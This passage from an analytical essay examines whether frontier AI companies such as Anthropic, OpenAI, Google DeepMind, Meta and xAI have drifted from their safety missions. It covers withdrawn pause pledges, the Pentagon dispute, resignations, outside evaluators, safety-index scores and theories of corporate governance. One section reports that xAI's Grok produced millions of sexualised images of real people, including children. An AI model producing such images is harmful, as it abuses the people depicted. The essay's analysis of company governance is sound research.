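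*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Google, when asked about the deletion, pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. That is a respectable argument for working with elected governments. But employees and customers could tell from the old principles what Google would refuse to do, and now its managers can decide case by case. Google also did not highlight the deletion, so it was not fully open about the change. xAI was even less open when it gave up its public benefit status without announcing it.

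### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The original September 2023 version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures cannot keep up, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

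Anthropic removed that requirement on 24 February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation also influenced the decision.

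The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises, but accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied to the post on the forum LessWrong that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a "massive" change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders now think every AI company's safety promises are worthless.

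The critics are right about the size of the change, because a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors refuse to stop, and the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause in that case. However, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. It also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it weakened the promise before having to break it. The new policy adds public goals for safety, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review some of these reports.

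The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its expert reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They also found that xAI has risk thresholds but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one.

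OpenAI's executives can also overrule its internal safety advisers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, under which leaders "can approve or reject" the advisers' recommendations and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### Staff and money for safety

There is little evidence about resources because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. In the best-known case, OpenAI disbanded its team for long-term AI risks in 2024, less than a year after creating it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this alongside press reports that employees thought OpenAI had failed an early test of its promise to make AI safe. Disbanding a team removes a group with its own leader and a claim on the budget, but it does not prove that the company does less safety work, since the researchers may continue that work elsewhere in the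 company.

At xAI, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. This is worse than what they found at OpenAI, but it may not be drift, because a company cannot move resources away from work it never did. A ranking of companies by safety would differ from a ranking by drift, since a company that began with high ambitions can drift a good deal and still be more careful than one that never had any.

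### When the mission costs money

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is the best evidence against drift at any of the four companies, since Anthropic could have dropped its limit to keep the contract.

The limit had once been broader, though. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses but began seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system in one such strike, but said the use did not violate the company's limits because a human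 had made the final decision. Anthropic will struggle to enforce its remaining limits if it does not know how a customer uses its model.

xAI faced a different kind of test when its chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, in late December 2025. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a forum post, puts the total at over 4.4 million images in nine days, of which 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. It argues that xAI responded only to legal and financial pressure. The post chose its examples to show that companies invest in safety once harm becomes expensive, so it is not a neutral account. But people had reported Grok removing women's clothes from photographs in May 2025, and xAI had seven months to fix the problem before it exploded.

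OpenAI's record is harder to judge from outside. Its safety committee has asked it to delay models and met no resistance, but OpenAI has not said how much revenue the delays cost.

### Resignations, staff doubts and outside evaluators

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports'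 *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Employees who stayed also had doubts. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

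These doubts probably reflect both drift and staff who still take the mission seriously as the technology becomes more dangerous. Resignations have the same weakness as lawsuits for comparing companies. People who joined for the sake of safety are the most likely to leave in protest, so a company that never hired them will have few such resignations. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the companies would lose some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

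Both companies also gave outside organisations access that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

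This is evidence against drift, because a company that wanted to hide a decline in safety would have good reason to keep evaluators out. It is weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute, since neither company has yet lost much money because of an evaluator. Both companies could also have been responding to public alarm and the prospect of regulation.

### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where a C is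 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

One of the indicators assesses whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so using the overall scores to test whether structure matters would be partly circular. The last column of the table therefore excludes the whole governance area, which contains this indicator and otherwise covers the treatment of whistleblowers. Some entries in that column are ranges because the institute published the scores for separate areas only as letters.

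| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Overall score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust | 2.66 (C+) | 2.5–2.6 |
| OpenAI | A charity | 2.28 (C) | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | The founders of its parent, Alphabet | 2.01 (C) | 2.0–2.1 |
| Meta | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 (D+) | 1.2–1.3 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | 0.6–0.8 |

The companies rank in the same order when the governance area is left out of the score, so circular scoring does not explain the ranking. The two companies where a mission body controls most board seats rank highest, and the three under founder control rank below them. But Google DeepMind scores much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, and the gap between the best and worst founder-controlled companies is about twice the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Founder control therefore predicts a company's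 score rather poorly.

The changes since the previous edition, in December 2025, are harder to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the first edition based on evidence collected after the restructuring, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI fell from D to F and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. Both happened about two years after xAI gave up its public benefit status, so losing that status is unlikely to be the direct cause.

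The index also rewards openness. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it must assume official reports are true. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which a careful company might reasonably decline to sign. The grades are useful for distinguishing Anthropic from xAI but much less useful for distinguishing OpenAI from Google DeepMind.

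### Why five companies cannot settle the question

If the ranking were pure luck, the two companies with mission bodies would still take the top two places one time in ten. The ranking is therefore suggestive at best, and factors other than structure or luck could also explain it.

Leaders' beliefs may explain both the structure and the safety record. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a trust because they were already worried about AI, and they might have run an ordinary corporation just as carefully. The companies also differ in funding and age. Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's profits, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have had to raise large sums. xAI dates from 2023 and has had much less time than Google DeepMind to build a safety team.

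A statistical model with four explanations (structure, beliefs, funding and age) and a constant has five numbers to adjust. Fitted to only five companies, it could normally match every score exactly, even if all four explanations were wrong. Adding the index's other four companies would help a little, but three are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French, so they work under different laws.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic promised to pause in 2023 and withdrew the promise in 2026, with the same trust and many of the same leaders in place both times. Something else must have changed, and Anthropic cites competition. But the trust's appointees did not hold a majority of the board until April 2026, two months after the withdrawal, so nobody can say whether a board with that majority would have kept the promise.

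### Does competition outweigh structure?

The best evidence that competition causes drift is that four companies with very different owners weakened the same kind of pledge. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the danger as a race to the bottom, in which companies develop models faster than they can make them safe. OpenAI joined the race even though its own charter had warned of one "without time for adequate safety precautions".

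Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But according to the Future of Life Institute, each would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A company held back mainly by competition would be expected to set these conditions, but a company that never intended to pause could also set them without giving anything up.

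*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that many AI startups lose money so quickly that their managers worry about survival as well as market share. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Google and Meta are hugely profitable and weakened their pledges too. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) similarly finds, from case studies of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, that the companies' safety structures lost influence when the pressure to release products grew. Three case studies cannot show how often this happens, but they cover a company controlled by a charity (OpenAI), one controlled by its founder (Meta) and one with dispersed shareholders (Microsoft).

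*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, draws on the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to explain more specifically where the pressure comes from. In their theory, a bidder who plans to abandon a listed company's social aims can offer more for its shares. Each small shareholder takes the money, knowing that one vote will not decide the outcome, so boards drop the aims first to avoid a takeover. This cannot easily happen at Anthropic or SpaceX, because public shareholders do not have enough votes to sell control.

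The chapter argues that AI startups protected themselves against the wrong people, because their most dangerous "superstakeholders" are employees and technology suppliers who share in the profits and can cripple the company by leaving. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The theory fits the events of November 2023 very well but those of November 2026 less well, because many of the employees who doubted that their companies' models were safe to release presumably owned shares that could lose value if a release was delayed. Equity gives staff a reason to favour profit, but it doesn't seem to determine their views.

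Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that any corporate structure can solve the problem. Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review of Tallarita's article summarizes three reasons. A company that restrains itself can lose its staff and knowledge to one that does not. Investors will prefer companies that don't restrict the pursuit of profit. Corporate governance works by giving someone the right to decide what to do when something unexpected happens, which doesn't help if nobody can control the AI any longer. Tallarita therefore wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate nuclear or biological hazards, with good corporate governance helping "in the transitional phase" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

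Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff supports Tallarita's point about losing people. The point about investors looks weaker after Anthropic's listing, in which investors paid tens of billions of dollars for shares that can never outvote the founders. But Anthropic does not cap profits, and it is an exceptional company. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that "celebrity" startups can raise money on terms that investors would refuse other startups. Most startups with such a structure would struggle to raise money or hire good people.

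Weiss also calls these structures "fragile". Disinterested directors may know too little about the technology to spot a danger, and they may give in to investors or suppliers if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss thinks profit caps can backfire, because owners with less to gain in the long run have less reason to give up money now for safety.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg give structure more credit in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), where they argue that it affects how boards see a decision. Anthropic's trust exists only to oversee a company whose business is its mission, so its board has to judge a military contract by what it means for safe AI. OpenAI's Foundation also receives money from its company and has committed $25 billion to causes such as curing diseases, so OpenAI can describe a Pentagon contract as a way to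 fund them. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2025) recommends stronger legal safeguards for companies like Anthropic, especially against investors.

Their account fits what the two companies did, but so does the simpler explanation that Anthropic's leaders cared more about the limits. The trust did not yet have its majority when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and nobody has shown that the trustees influenced the decision. Weiss's analysis suggests that directors of an ordinary corporation could also have refused, by arguing that refusing would benefit shareholders in the long run.

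Investors in an ordinary company could have replaced directors who turned down a large customer, but Anthropic's investors could not easily do so. At the margin, structure probably works by letting leaders who already want to protect the mission lose some money without losing their jobs. It gives them no reason to want to protect it, and it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause when its leaders thought the promise unwise. A much better test would be a case in which executives wanted to release a model and a trust or charity stopped them, but no such case is public.
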